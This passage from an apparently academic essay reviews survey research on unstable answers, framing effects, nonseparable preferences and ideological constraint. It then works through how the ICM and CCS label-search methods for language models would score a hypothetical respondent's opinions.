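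The difference suggests that many people answered because the interviewer seemed to expect it. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, repeated the comparison with three invented issues and also concluded that people offer such opinions largely because they feel pressure to answer. Smith, in *Educated Don't Knows*, points to another sign of pressure. Less educated people were more likely than others to give an opinion on invented or very obscure laws, but not when the question offered a way out, such as "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?"

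*Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* (Jones) reports a later YouGov poll in Britain about the invented Act. In the poll, 9% wanted to repeal the Act and 9% wanted to keep it. Men were twice as likely as women to have a view.

Pressure explains why people answer at all, but not which answer they give. Smith distinguishes people who mistake the invented law for a real one, which seems to be rare, from people who guess what it does and people who choose blindly to hide their ignorance. The guessers are the concern here. They answer from real attitudes, such as general trust in government, so their opinions on the invented law should fit quite well with their other opinions. A search for coherent labels could therefore fill in Ruth's view of the Public Affairs Act as readily as her view of health spending.

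A "no opinion" option filters out some of these answers. It also has a large effect on questions about real issues, where Smith reports that offering "don't know" typically raises the share of people who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. But the option may filter out too many people, since Smith estimates that between a third and a half of those who decline to take a side are torn between the sides rather than without an opinion.

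### Answering from whatever comes to mind

The accounts of unstable answers in the previous section have trouble explaining wording effects. In the black-and-white model, people either have a fixed opinion, which wording should not change, or answer at random, so the wording should hardly matter. If people instead have fixed opinions and make careless mistakes in reporting them, a change of wording should not push the mistakes in one direction. Fixed opinions could still explain the effects if changing the words changed the question, but this is hard to believe of the disease problem.

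Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed a different model, which rests on three assumptions. First, on most issues, most people have reasons to favour each side, which the paper calls considerations. Second, people answer a question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment. Third, which considerations come to mind depends partly on chance, though people are more likely to think of ones they have thought about recently.

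One interviewee, a teacher, strongly favoured higher government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted to cut spending because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher had clear reasons both times and showed no sign of being torn.

Suppose, more simply, that 60% of Ruth's considerations about immigration favour cutting it and 40% count against, and that she bases each answer on one drawn at random. She will say yes to cutting it 60% of the time. If she is asked twice, the probability that she says yes and then no is .6 × .4 = .24, and no and then yes is just as likely, so she will contradict herself 48% of the time. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would do so 50% of the time, and it would take a hundred answers or more to tell the two apart with any confidence.

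If Ruth thought of several considerations and went with the majority, her answers would be steadier:

| Considerations that come to mind | Chance that she says yes | Chance that two answers conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 3 | 65% | 46% |
| 9 | 73% | 39% |
| 25 | 85% | 26% |

In every row, 60% of her considerations favor "yes" and 40% favor "no". This balance is the stable thing about her, and she can't convey it by answering "yes" or "no". When she thinks of more considerations, she is more likely to answer "yes", but that answer still leaves out the two fifths of her reasons that favor "no".

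The model also explains why wording affects some people more than others. Suppose a question mentions families separated at the border, and this makes each consideration against cutting immigration twice as likely to come to mind. Ruth's chance of saying yes falls from 60% to .6 / (.6 + .8) = 43%. For somebody with 95% of their considerations on the yes side, the chance falls only from 95% to 90%. Zaller and Feldman cite experiments by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues that fit this pattern. In those experiments, earlier questions changed later answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and thought it important, and had no effect on the others.

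Asking the same question repeatedly would not have revealed any of this. If 82% of a person's considerations favour one side and they base each answer on just one of them, their answers will look exactly like those of someone with a firm opinion who misreports it 18% of the time, however many times they are asked. Only a change in wording or context would distinguish the two, because it would push the first person's answers in a predictable direction.

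#### How well the evidence supports the model

Zaller and Feldman tested the model on a 1987 survey in which 457 people were interviewed in May and 360 of them again in June. Half the respondents answered a question and then told the interviewer what had gone through their minds. The other half said what the main ideas in the question brought to mind before they answered it. About three quarters of this second group showed some sign of conflict on each of the three issues.

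People whose remarks conflicted were also more likely to change their answers. In the group that explained its answers afterwards, 87% to 96% of those whose remarks all favoured one side gave the same answer at both interviews. Among those whose remarks were evenly divided, 50% to 59% did, although there were at most eleven such people on any issue.

This evidence is partly circular. Someone who says yes in May and no in June, and gives a reason each time, will have remarks on both sides even if they made up both reasons on the spot. The other half of the sample is a better test because those people made their remarks before answering, and the relationship was weaker among them. Between 73% and 88% of people with one-sided remarks gave the same answer twice, compared with 54% to 63% of those whose remarks were evenly split. Zaller and Feldman attribute the weaker relationship mainly to mistakes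 in classifying the remarks. They may be right, but we would also expect it if people in the first half invented some of their explanations after answering.

Remarks from a single interview barely predicted whether a person would change their answer. People seem to see an issue from one angle at a time, as the teacher did. So asking Ruth whether she feels torn about immigration would not reliably show whether her considerations conflict.

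One prediction failed. If answers come from a hasty sample of considerations, people who stop and think should give more stable answers, but among people who knew little about politics, those who discussed the question first gave less stable ones. On job guarantees, for example, the correlation between their answers across interviews was .45, compared with .68 for those who answered straight away. Discussion had no clear effect among the most knowledgeable. Zaller and Feldman note that the comparison was unfair, because only the group that answered straight away had an explicit "no interest" option, and many people with weak views took it. But they also cite experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which giving reasons made people's stated attitudes less reliable. One explanation is that people mention reasons that are easy to put into words and neglect their feelings. If so, asking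 people to justify their answers may only replace one biased sample of considerations with another.

Earlier questions can also make answers more coherent. Zaller and Feldman report an experiment in which Michael Milburn asked people to say everything that came to mind about liberals or conservatives. Among people who already leaned one way, those who had done this gave more ideologically consistent answers to later policy questions than those who had not. The measured coherence of their opinions therefore depended partly on what the interviewer had asked first.

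Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still thought the core of the model was sound, but he believed that his 1992 book had neglected opinions that politicians cannot easily shape and that people may not be able to express in a survey. His example is President Kennedy's belief in 1963 that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls showed no such commitment among voters to South Vietnam, but Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right. He also cites evidence from Gabriel Lenz that people adopt their party leaders' positions in surveys and then give those positions little weight when they vote. What people say when prompted can therefore leave out things that matter to them and include things that don't.

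### When it makes sense to change an answer

A change of answer is sometimes a sensible response to new information rather than a weakness in the person or the question. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie (2006) had people pour water from a full glass into an empty one until each was half full. When asked for the "half-empty" glass, people tended to hand over the one that had started full. "Half empty" and "half full" describe the same amount of water, but a listener can learn something from which phrase a speaker picks. Similarly, a patient who hears a doctor quote the survival rate might reasonably take it as a mild recommendation.

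The disease problem may contain a hint of this kind. David Mandel (2014) argued that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, which makes the certain option better than it is under the other wording. He found no framing effect when the options specified "exactly" 200 saved and "exactly" 400 dead. But Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson still found the effect in their own versions with "exactly". Different readings of the numbers may explain some of the switching, but probably not most of it.

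A person's preference on one issue can also depend on what happens on another. Such preferences are called nonseparable. A Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe may be an example. When interviewers asked half the sample whether the United States should admit communist reporters, 37% said yes. They asked the other half first whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured. In that half, 73% then supported admitting the communist reporters.

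In Zaller and Feldman's model, the first question brings fairness to mind. But some respondents may have had a settled view all along, namely that each country should admit the other's reporters if and only if the other does the same. Suppose someone values the possible outcomes as follows:

- both countries admit reporters: 3
- neither does: 2
- only Russia does: 1
- only the United States does: 0

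Let p be the probability this person assigns to Russia admitting American reporters. Admitting Russian reporters is then worth 3p, and refusing them is worth p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p, so admitting them is worth more when p is greater than a half. With the same values, a person will say no if they assume that Russia will refuse, and yes if the earlier question has led them to picture Americans reporting from Moscow.

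Lacy (2001), in *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses*, tested this explanation in two survey experiments. Nonseparable preferences explained why answers changed with the order of the questions, while political information, partisanship and ideology did not. The same mechanism could make answers vary over time, since people's expectations about one issue may change between interviews and alter their answers on another.

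Asking about the conditions directly should distinguish a conditional preference from a passing thought about fairness. An interviewer could ask whether the United States should admit the reporters if Russia admits American reporters, and whether it should if Russia does not. A person with a settled conditional view should give the same pair of answers each time, whatever comes before the questions. If the pair changes from one interview to the next, the person probably had no such view.

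Ruth's answers on money may also be conditional. She wants more spent on health and doesn't want higher taxes. These answers conflict only if the extra money has to come from taxes, and she may be assuming that the government would cut something else. Labelling each question "yes" or "no" leaves this condition out, and a search that changed one of the labels to make the set more consistent would be changing an answer that wasn't a mistake.

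### What to do with two conflicting answers

If the conflict comes from careless mistakes, averaging is the right remedy, since the mistakes tend to cancel out over many answers. Averaging also makes sense if the answers are samples from a mixture of considerations, but then the average itself is the result. A person who says yes six times out of ten has a balance of about .6, and rounding this up to "yes" discards the information that the repeated questions were meant to collect. Ten answers also give only a rough estimate. If the true balance is .6, the typical error is the square root of (.6 × .4 / 10), or about 15 percentage points.

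An average over different wordings also depends on which wordings the researcher chose and how often each is used. If Ruth's chance of saying yes is 60% under one wording and 43% under another, using each equally often gives an average of 51.5%. Using the second three times as often gives 47%, so she becomes more likely to say no than yes. Consistency rules don't determine how often to use each wording. When answers depend on something irrelevant, as prices can depend on an arbitrary number people have just seen, averaging combines the irrelevant influences without removing them.

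Keeping one answer is justified when there is a reason to trust it more, as with the students who saw their combined gambles written out. A respondent who sees both wordings side by side may recognise that one misled her. If a wording gave her false information, her answer to an accurate one should count. Tversky and Kahneman also suggest asking "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?", and choosing the description that best predicts how the person will experience the outcome. They acknowledge that the description can change the experience itself. Their suggestion works better for choices about one's own life than for questions such as immigration, where most of the consequences fall on other people.

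In the remaining cases, the researcher should record what the answer depends on. If the preference is conditional, the researcher should keep both answers and the conditions under which each holds. If the person is torn between considerations, the researcher should note which wordings lead to yes and which to no. If only the sound of a name changed the person's answer, neither answer should count as an opinion about the policy.

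Ruth's two answers about the poor do not yet show which of these cases applies. Until someone asks her about a named programme, it is safest to record, in the wording of each question, that she opposes spending more on "welfare" and supports spending more on "assistance to the poor".

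## Measuring how far opinions hang together across issues

Repeating and rewording a question can show how firmly Ruth holds an opinion on one issue, but ICM depends mostly on how well her opinions on other issues predict that opinion. Political scientists call this "constraint". Converse defined it as the success we would have in predicting a person's other attitudes from one we already know. In the 1960s, for instance, an American who opposed expanding Social Security was probably a conservative and probably also opposed steeply progressive income taxes.

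If constraint is strong, a few of a person's answers are enough to predict the rest. If it is weak, the answers that fit together best may be a poor guide to the person's views, even when those views are firm.

### Correlations and factor models

The simplest measure of constraint is the correlation between people's answers to two questions, coded so that a higher number always means a more liberal answer. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that the other accounts for. If the correlation is .3, for example, one answer accounts for 9% of the variation in the other.

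A factor model summarises many correlations at once. It assumes that each person has a position on an unseen scale, usually running from left to right, and that every answer depends partly on this position:

answer of person i to question j = β_j × x_i + everything else

Here x_i is the person's position and β_j, the loading, measures how strongly the question is linked to the scale. Suppose answers and positions both have a variance of 1, and "everything else" is unrelated from one question to the next. The correlation between answers to two questions is then the product of their loadings, and the square of a question's loading is the share of the variation in its answers that position accounts for. If every pair of questions correlates at .15, each loading is √.15 = .39, and left-right position accounts for 15% of the variation in answers to each question.

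A model can include a second scale, for instance to separate economic from social issues. It can also let the loadings change over time, since an issue such as abortion may become more closely tied to ideology. *Constrained Citizens?* (Hare, 2021) does this in a model of American opinion from 1980 to 2016.

Noise makes opinions look less connected than they are. If the answers to two questions have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, then

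observed correlation = correlation between latent attitudes × √(r₁ × r₂).

With reliabilities of .4, latent attitudes that correlate at .5 produce answers that correlate at only .2.

### Candidates and voters in 1958

Converse compared 1958 congressional candidates with a national sample of the public, using similar questions on seven domestic and foreign issues. The table gives the average strength of association between answers, from 0 to 1, ignoring its direction.

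| Average association between | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | .53 | .23 |
| Two foreign issues | .37 | .23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | .25 | .11 |
| An issue and party preference | .39 | .11 |

Even across domestic and foreign issues, candidates' views were slightly more closely linked than the public's views were on domestic issues alone. The gap between candidates and the public was very large for some pairs of issues. Views on government job guarantees and federal housing, for example, were associated at .59 for candidates and .08 for the public.

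Noise could account for much of this gap. If the public's answers had a reliability of about .4, as the panel described earlier suggests, correcting for unreliability would raise the .23 for domestic issues to roughly .23 / .4 = .58, which is as high as the candidates' figure. But the correction does not separate errors from nonattitudes, so the .58 may describe only the people who have opinions on both issues.

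The gap in the last row is harder to attribute to noise. People report their party much more reliably than their opinions, so correcting for noise raises the public's .11 only to about .2, still well below the candidates' .39. So in 1958, many ordinary Americans with real opinions had probably not matched them to a party the way candidates had.

Politicians might also look more consistent than the public because of the proposals they vote on or the incentives of office. *The Structure of Political Choices* compares the two groups to tell these explanations apart, and finds that neither accounts for the gap.

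### Where packages of opinions come from

Converse distinguished logical, psychological and social sources of constraint, and thought that logic mattered least. Few pairs of political opinions contradict each other. Ruth's seven questions make 21 pairs, and her answers might be a straightforward contradiction in only one of them, "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", if the two phrases mean the same to her. Wanting more health spending without higher taxes need not be a contradiction, and other people combine opinions in a similar way. Converse reports that Americans who wanted more welfare services also tended to be keener on cutting taxes, even if this meant putting off important things.

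Rules against logical contradiction therefore rarely apply to the answers in a typical opinion survey. Almost all the coherence a search can find there must come from the other two sources.

The psychological source is a broad idea that seems to connect many narrower ones. Someone who believes that society advances through the survival of the fittest may feel that views on welfare, trade unions and taxes all follow from that belief. Converse calls this "quasi-logical", because the connections feel necessary to people who hold the ideas, but outsiders may combine the same ideas differently. The Shakers, for example, were a religious community that withdrew from the world and dressed plainly, as the Amish do, but they did not share the Amish distrust of machines. They prized labour-saving inventions and built a forerunner of the washing machine.

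Social constraint arises partly because people in the same position in society often share interests, which can lead them to the same set of views. Converse thought it mattered more that a very small number of people assemble ideas into packages, which everyone else learns from them. A person can learn that two positions go together without learning why. Most Americans of the time would have known that communists were atheists, but Converse doubted that more than a quarter would even try to explain the connection.

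The opinions that go together change over time. In the 1960s the campaign against alcohol seemed to belong naturally with the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left, who defended their combination of views equally well. A base model would learn whichever combinations were common in its training text and would predict those most easily.

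If people connected the opinions in these packages by reasoning, changing their minds on one issue should lead them to adjust their views on related ones. Coppock and Green (2022) tested this in survey experiments with members of the public and political elites. Even among people whose opinions were highly constrained, changing one attitude did not necessarily change the others. The samples were not representative, and people may need more time to work through the implications than a survey allows; McGuire's students had a week. But the result makes it risky to treat a correlation between opinions as a reason to revise them. If Ruth changes her mind about immigration, it doesn't follow that she should change her answers on the issues that usually go with it.

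### Whether constraint has increased

Voters' opinions on different issues became only slightly more correlated between 1972 and 2004, although American parties have moved much further apart since Converse's study. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) measured this in *Partisans without Constraint*, using national election survey questions on 47 issues. The average correlation between two issues was .15, and it rose by .02 per decade. The average correlation between an issue and party loyalty was similar, at .17, but it rose by .05 per decade. This rise was steepest for moral issues such as abortion, which had almost no connection with party in the early 1970s.

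Baldassarri and Gelman conclude that people mostly sorted themselves into parties without changing their opinions. For example, a man who opposes abortion and wants lower taxes might vote Democratic because his parents did, then switch to the Republicans as the differences between the parties become clearer. Both opinions now match his party, though neither has changed. If enough people do this, a model can predict people's answers more accurately from a description such as "Republican", but no more accurately from their answers to other questions.

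The increase, small on average, also differed between groups. On civil rights and moral issues, constraint grew faster among people interested in politics than among the rest. It grew among the richest third of Americans, while constraint on civil rights changed little among the poorest third.

Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, are more optimistic. They analysed three panels, from 1972–76, 1992–96 and 2011–14, with a factor model that separates people's underlying preferences from errors in their answers, and found that ideological structure increased over time. They report in *Why we should be more optimistic about the competency of American voters* (2016) that in the 1970s, preferences on abortion correlated at only .21 with ideology and −.12 with party, so supporters of abortion rights were slightly more likely to be Republicans. Both links were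 stronger in later panels. They also found that most of the increase in coherence was among less politically sophisticated people, which seems to conflict with Baldassarri and Gelman's results.

The studies differ enough that both could be right. Baldassarri and Gelman correlated people's actual answers on dozens of issues, and their data end in 2004. Freeze and Montgomery used only five or six items in each panel, including ideology itself, and estimated what the correlations would be without measurement error. This correction changes the results most for less sophisticated people if their answers contain the most error. But here too, the corrected correlations may describe only those who have opinions.

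Newer work suggests that the links between issues have also begun to strengthen. In the Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, an interview about research then under way, Austin Kozlowski describes a study with James Murphy that found Americans' positions on different issues increasingly align with one another and with their party. Baldassarri and Gelman's finding of near-stability is therefore best read as applying only to the period up to 2004.

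### Stable opinions that fit no package

Weak constraint could mean that people have few real opinions, or that they combine real opinions in unusual ways. Converse rejected the second explanation because the public's answers were so unstable. He estimated from voting records that 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same side of an issue two years apart, compared with 13 in 20 people in his panel. Some people could still hold stable opinions in unusual combinations despite that average, and measuring this requires asking the same people about several issues more than once.

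David Broockman collected such data in 2014, interviewing 1,137 Americans in January and 513 of them again in late February. For each of 13 policies, people chose from a range of options. Current policy was in the middle, with each party's typical position on either side and more extreme positions beyond those. Broockman (2016) used these answers to argue that many people hold real opinions that don't follow a left-right pattern.

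Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, used the same data to estimate how common this is. Their model splits each answer into three parts:

y_ijt = β_j x_i + ν_ij + ε_ijt

The first part, β_j x_i, is what the person's left-right position predicts for the issue. The second, ν_ij, is the person's lasting departure from that prediction, so it is the same in January and February. The third, ε_ijt, is whatever differs between the two interviews. Correlations across issues show how large the first part is, and correlations over time show how large the first two are together.

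On average across issues, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation, idiosyncratic opinion for 42% and instability for 45%. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) So about 56% of the variation was stable, and only a quarter of that followed the left-right scale.

The shares varied a good deal by issue, with Medicare the most ideological and immigration the most idiosyncratic. People had firm views on immigration and marijuana, but their answers on other issues barely predicted those views. Views on trade unions were the least stable. In a survey of state legislators that asked some of the same questions, ideology accounted for 55% of the variation, compared with 15% for the public, so the method can find strong constraint where it exists.

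The results also differed by political knowledge. Ideology accounted for 23% of the variation among more knowledgeable people and 12% among less knowledgeable people, while instability accounted for 38% and 51% respectively. Views on guns and unions were the best predictors of other opinions for less knowledgeable people but some of the worst for more knowledgeable people. A single pattern of "what goes with what" would therefore fit one group better than the other.

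How much variation in opinion is classed as ideology rather than idiosyncrasy depends partly on the statistical model. When Lauderdale and colleagues added a second scale, the share due to ideology rose from 14% to 24%, while instability stayed the same. About ten percentage points of what had looked idiosyncratic were therefore predictable. A language model may capture finer patterns than two scales can, and could perhaps predict even more.

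Some of the idiosyncratic share may also come from something other than opinion. The interviews were only about six weeks apart, so some people may have remembered and repeated their first answers. Others may have misunderstood a question the same way both times, or reacted the same way to the sound of a name.

### Whether people with mixed views are moderates

Someone who gives liberal answers to half the questions and conservative answers to the rest could be a centrist on every issue, or could hold strong liberal views on some issues and strong conservative views on others. Both kinds of people would get the same middling score on a left-right scale, although they want quite different things.

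Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, tried to tell such people apart using surveys of more than 280,000 Americans. Their statistical model assigns each person to one of three types according to which makes the person's pattern of answers most probable:

- **One-dimensional:** each person has a position on a left-right scale, which affects all their answers.
- **Idiosyncratic:** each question has its own probability of a "yes", which is the same for everybody of this type.
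- **Inattentive:** the probability of a "yes" is 50% on every question.

The method classified 73% of people as one-dimensional, 21% as idiosyncratic and 6% as inattentive. Many people with mixed answers were in the one-dimensional group, and Fowler and colleagues concluded that they were true centrists. To check this, the researchers looked at two questions about the minimum wage. A centrist should oppose both abolishing it and raising it to $15 an hour, which means giving one liberal and one conservative answer. The people the model placed in the middle of the scale were the most likely to oppose both.

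Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, object that the comparison between types is unfair. The one-dimensional type can fit people anywhere along a line, but the idiosyncratic type describes only a single point. Voters who are conservative on economic issues and liberal on social ones don't fit a left-right scale, and neither do voters with the reverse views. Yet the two groups cannot share the idiosyncratic type, because an equal mixture of them would have a 50% chance of a "yes" on every question, which describes nobody in either group. If the type fits one group, most of the other will end up on the line, near the middle, where they look like moderates.

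To see how much this matters, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 5,000 people whose views in each of 15 policy areas were unrelated to their views in the others. They mixed these with equal numbers of people who were partly or wholly ideological, then applied Fowler and colleagues' model. It classified three quarters of the people with no overall ideology as one-dimensional. In another test, they simulated populations with the same correlations between issues as the real surveys but only one kind of person. The model classified about as many people as one-dimensional as it had in the real data, so we can't infer from the 73% how many people really are one-dimensional.

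Even if the classification were right, ideology could still explain little of how a person answers each question. Suppose that liberals give the liberal answer to each question 65% of the time and conservatives 35% of the time. Ideology then accounts for only .15² / .25 = 9% of the variation in each answer. But a liberal is over 300 times more likely than someone tossing coins to give exactly 86 liberal answers to 133 such questions. A model can therefore classify a person with near certainty and still predict their opinion on any particular issue poorly. Fowler and colleagues say that their one-dimensional type leaves room for idiosyncratic answers to single questions.

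The evidence on what people with mixed views want is divided. Fowler and colleagues found that their moderates chose unpopular positions (those supported by fewer than 35% of people) less often than liberals and conservatives did. Broockman's 2014 survey offered a wider range of options on each issue. On a typical issue, only 18% of people wanted a policy more moderate than both parties', and people with mixed views were no more likely to want one than consistent liberals or conservatives. Broockman's survey is more direct evidence about moderation, because people can express a moderate position only if the survey offers one.

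According to Strength In Numbers (2026), the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal political party and used a language model to group the descriptions. Most people who called themselves moderates did not fall into a centrist group. Many wanted a party focused on the cost of living or on political reform. This suggests that a label such as "moderate" is a weak basis for filling in someone's answers. It doesn't settle the dispute, because calling oneself a moderate isn't the same as scoring in the middle of a scale.

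Broockman and Lauderdale propose asking people about many issues, offering several options for each, and repeating the questions. Recovering Ruth's values would require much the same data.

### How much other answers can recover

An example with invented numbers shows how much of a person's opinions could be lost by inferring each one from the rest. Suppose that ideology accounts for 20% of the variation in people's answers to a typical question, stable but idiosyncratic opinion 40%, and instability the remaining 40%. Suppose also that only ideology connects one answer to another.

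Predicting each answer from the others can then recover at most 20% of the variation, however many other answers we have. With a limited number it recovers less. If k other questions are all equally closely tied to ideology, the share is

k × .2² / (1 + (k − 1) × .2),

which is 14% for ten questions and 19% for a hundred. A faithful account of each person would keep 60%, because the idiosyncratic opinions are as real and lasting as the ideological ones. Prediction from other answers therefore misses at least two thirds of what it should keep.

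We can also work out how often it would put Ruth on the wrong side of an issue. If opinions and errors follow bell curves, with half of people on each side, a guess that correlates at r with a person's lasting opinion is on the right side with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

| Basis for guessing Ruth's lasting opinion | Correlation with that opinion | Chance of the right side |
|---|---|---|
| Her ideology, known perfectly from other answers | .58 | 70% |
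| One answer to the question itself | .77 | 78% |
| One answer, combined with her ideology | .82 | 80% |
| The average of two answers | .87 | 83% |

A single answer from Ruth is a better guide to her view on an issue than the best possible prediction from her other opinions, even though 40% of the variation in such answers is noise. Knowing her ideology as well helps a little, but asking her again helps more. The single answer's advantage over the prediction would shrink if her answers were less stable, and it might disappear on an issue such as trade unions.

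A description of Ruth might add information missing from her other answers. If she worked in a hospital, for instance, knowing that might help predict her view of health spending. Idiosyncrasy also matters less when estimating a group's average opinion, since individual departures in opposite directions largely cancel out. Predictions about Ruth herself would be wrong mainly on the issues where she disagrees with people who otherwise think like her.

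The predicted answers would also look more coherent than real ones. They all depend on a single left-right position, so they would correlate perfectly between issues across people. The lasting opinions behind people's real answers would correlate at only .2 / .6 = .33. A search that keeps the best-fitting set would therefore tend to keep the predictions rather than Ruth's actual opinions.

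## Running the search for the most coherent labels

How far ICM would move from Ruth's answers depends on how it scores a set of labels and how it gets from one set to the next.

Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced an earlier method that relied on consistency alone, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activity. The training pushes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to the same question to add up to 1, and one of them towards 0. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% when the researchers asked the models directly. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any way of dividing the questions into two groups can satisfy these conditions perfectly. When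 they ended each film review with either "Banana" or "Shed", CCS often sorted the reviews by that word rather than by whether they were favourable. ICM keeps some consistency rules but relies mainly on mutual predictability.

### How ICM scores a set of labels

To measure mutual predictability, ICM hides one label, shows the base model all the other items with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives the hidden label. It repeats this for every item and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities:

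P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items)

Here D is the labelled set, xᵢ is an item and yᵢ is its label. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the highest possible value is 0, reached when the model can predict every label with certainty from the others.

This sum differs from the logarithm of the probability of the whole set, which is the probability of the first label times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) uses the probability of the whole set to define coherence in its theory of why such methods can work. The difference matters for unusual opinions. Suppose that 90% of people say yes to both of two questions and the other 10% say no to both. "No, no" is a ninth as probable as "yes, yes", but both pairs get the top score of 0, because knowing one answer is enough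 to predict the other. So mutual predictability penalises opinions that a person's other opinions do not predict, and rare opinions can avoid the penalty if they predict one another.

A set in which every item has the same label can also score well, because a model that has just seen fifty items marked "true" will tend to predict "true" for the next one. To discourage this, ICM counts contradictions:

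I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

The indicator c is 1 if the labels of items i and j contradict each other and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues describe c as checking whether two labels are consistent, which suggests the opposite coding, but their formula uses the total as a penalty, so a contradiction must count as 1. Under the consistency rules, two solutions to the same maths problem cannot both be correct if they reach different answers, and reply A cannot be better than reply B while B is also better than A.

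The full score combines the two parts:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, which gives contradictions very little weight. The double sum counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction lowers the score by two points, about as much as a drop in the predicted probability of a single label from 80% to 77%. It is therefore not surprising that high-scoring sets still contained many contradictions, and that the researchers added a separate step to remove them.

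They illustrate the score with four claims. One is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another is the reverse. The other two make the same pair of comparisons between hacking a program's tests and writing correct code. There are 16 ways to label the four claims true or false, and requiring exactly one true claim in each pair leaves four. Two of these are mixed, such as favouring honesty but also hacked tests, and they should score poorly because the label on one pair makes the label on the other less likely. The remaining two are fully consistent, one favouring honesty and correct code and the other favouring lying and hacking. Honesty and correct code score higher only because the base model has learned from its training text what people usually mean by "harmless".

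### How the search chooses labels

With N yes-or-no items, there are 2ᴺ possible sets of labels. Ruth's seven questions have only 128, so a computer could score them all. But the main datasets in Wen and colleagues' study each had more than 2,000 items, so ICM searches for a good set with no guarantee of finding the best one. The search is based on simulated annealing, a standard technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as it proceeds.

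1. Pick a few items, typically eight, label them at random, and fix any contradictions between them.
2. Pick another item. It may already have a label, which allows the search to correct earlier mistakes. Unlabelled items that share a consistency rule with labelled ones are more likely to come up, for example by a factor of 100.
3. Give the item whichever label the model considers most probable after seeing all the other labelled items.
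4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination of labels for the two items and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Compare the new set's score with the old one's. If the score has risen, keep the change. If it has fallen by d points, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T is the temperature.
6. Lower the temperature and return to step 2.

The number of starting labels is a compromise. With none, the model has no examples of the task and does little better than guessing, but if every item starts with a random label, the search often gets stuck in a poor solution. Ruth has only seven questions, so using the standard eight starting labels would mean labeling all of them at random. This is another reason to score the 128 sets directly.

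Step 4 comes before step 5 so that the search can accept a correct label even if it contradicts several wrong ones. Suppose the existing labels for a maths problem are wrong but agree with one another. A correct label for a new solution will contradict them, and the search would probably reject the new label if it scored it straight away. The search therefore tries to revise the old labels first. According to the published pseudocode, it makes a revision only if the score rises, so some contradictions can remain.

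The temperature at step n is 10 / (1 + 0.99 × log n), with a minimum of 0.01. It falls quickly at first and then so slowly that no realistic search would reach the minimum. The temperature determines how strict the search is about labels that lower the score. A new label that does not affect how predictable the others are always lowers the score, because its own log probability is negative. If the model gives the label a 90% probability, adding it lowers the score by −50 × log 0.9, or 5.3 points. At 99%, the drop is 0.5 points.

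| Step | Temperature | Chance of keeping a label at 90% | Chance of keeping a label at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 18% | 85% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 5% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2% | 67% |

Later in the search, even a label that is 90% likely will usually be rejected unless it makes other labels easier to predict. Wen and colleagues noticed that a large α can cause too many rejections, and they sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search. Because the search is so strict, it also tends to label the easiest items first and use them as examples for the rest. In an opinion survey, these would be the questions on which a person's answer is easiest to guess, and their labels would influence all the others.

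### Scoring Ruth's answers

Suppose a researcher tells the model that Ruth votes for a conservative party, then runs the search on three of her questions. Ruth said yes to all three, but such a voter would typically say no. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each is the probability of a label given the other two labels in the same set.

| Question | Typical label | Probability | Ruth's answer | Probability |
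|---|---|---|---|---|
| More spending on health? | No | .8 | Yes | .4 |
| More spending on "assistance to the poor"? | No | .8 | Yes | .4 |
| Support abortion rights? | No | .7 | Yes | .3 |

Neither set contains a contradiction, so only mutual predictability affects the scores:

- typical labels: 50 × (log .8 + log .8 + log .7) = −40.1
- Ruth's answers: 50 × (log .4 + log .4 + log .3) = −151.8

Moving from the typical labels back to Ruth's answers would lower the score by 111.7 points. Even at the starting temperature of 10, the search would accept this move with probability e^(−11.17), or about 1 in 70,000. At the tenth step, the probability would be less than one in a million billion.

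These extreme odds come mostly from the settings. Multiplying the three probabilities gives .448 for the typical labels and .048 for Ruth's answers, a ratio of about 9.3 to 1. The acceptance rule raises this ratio to the power α/T, which is 5 at the start, giving about 70,000. If α were 20, the power would be 2 and the chance about 1 in 87. Wen and colleagues adjust α according to how fast the search runs, so these odds do not measure how likely Ruth is to hold her opinions.

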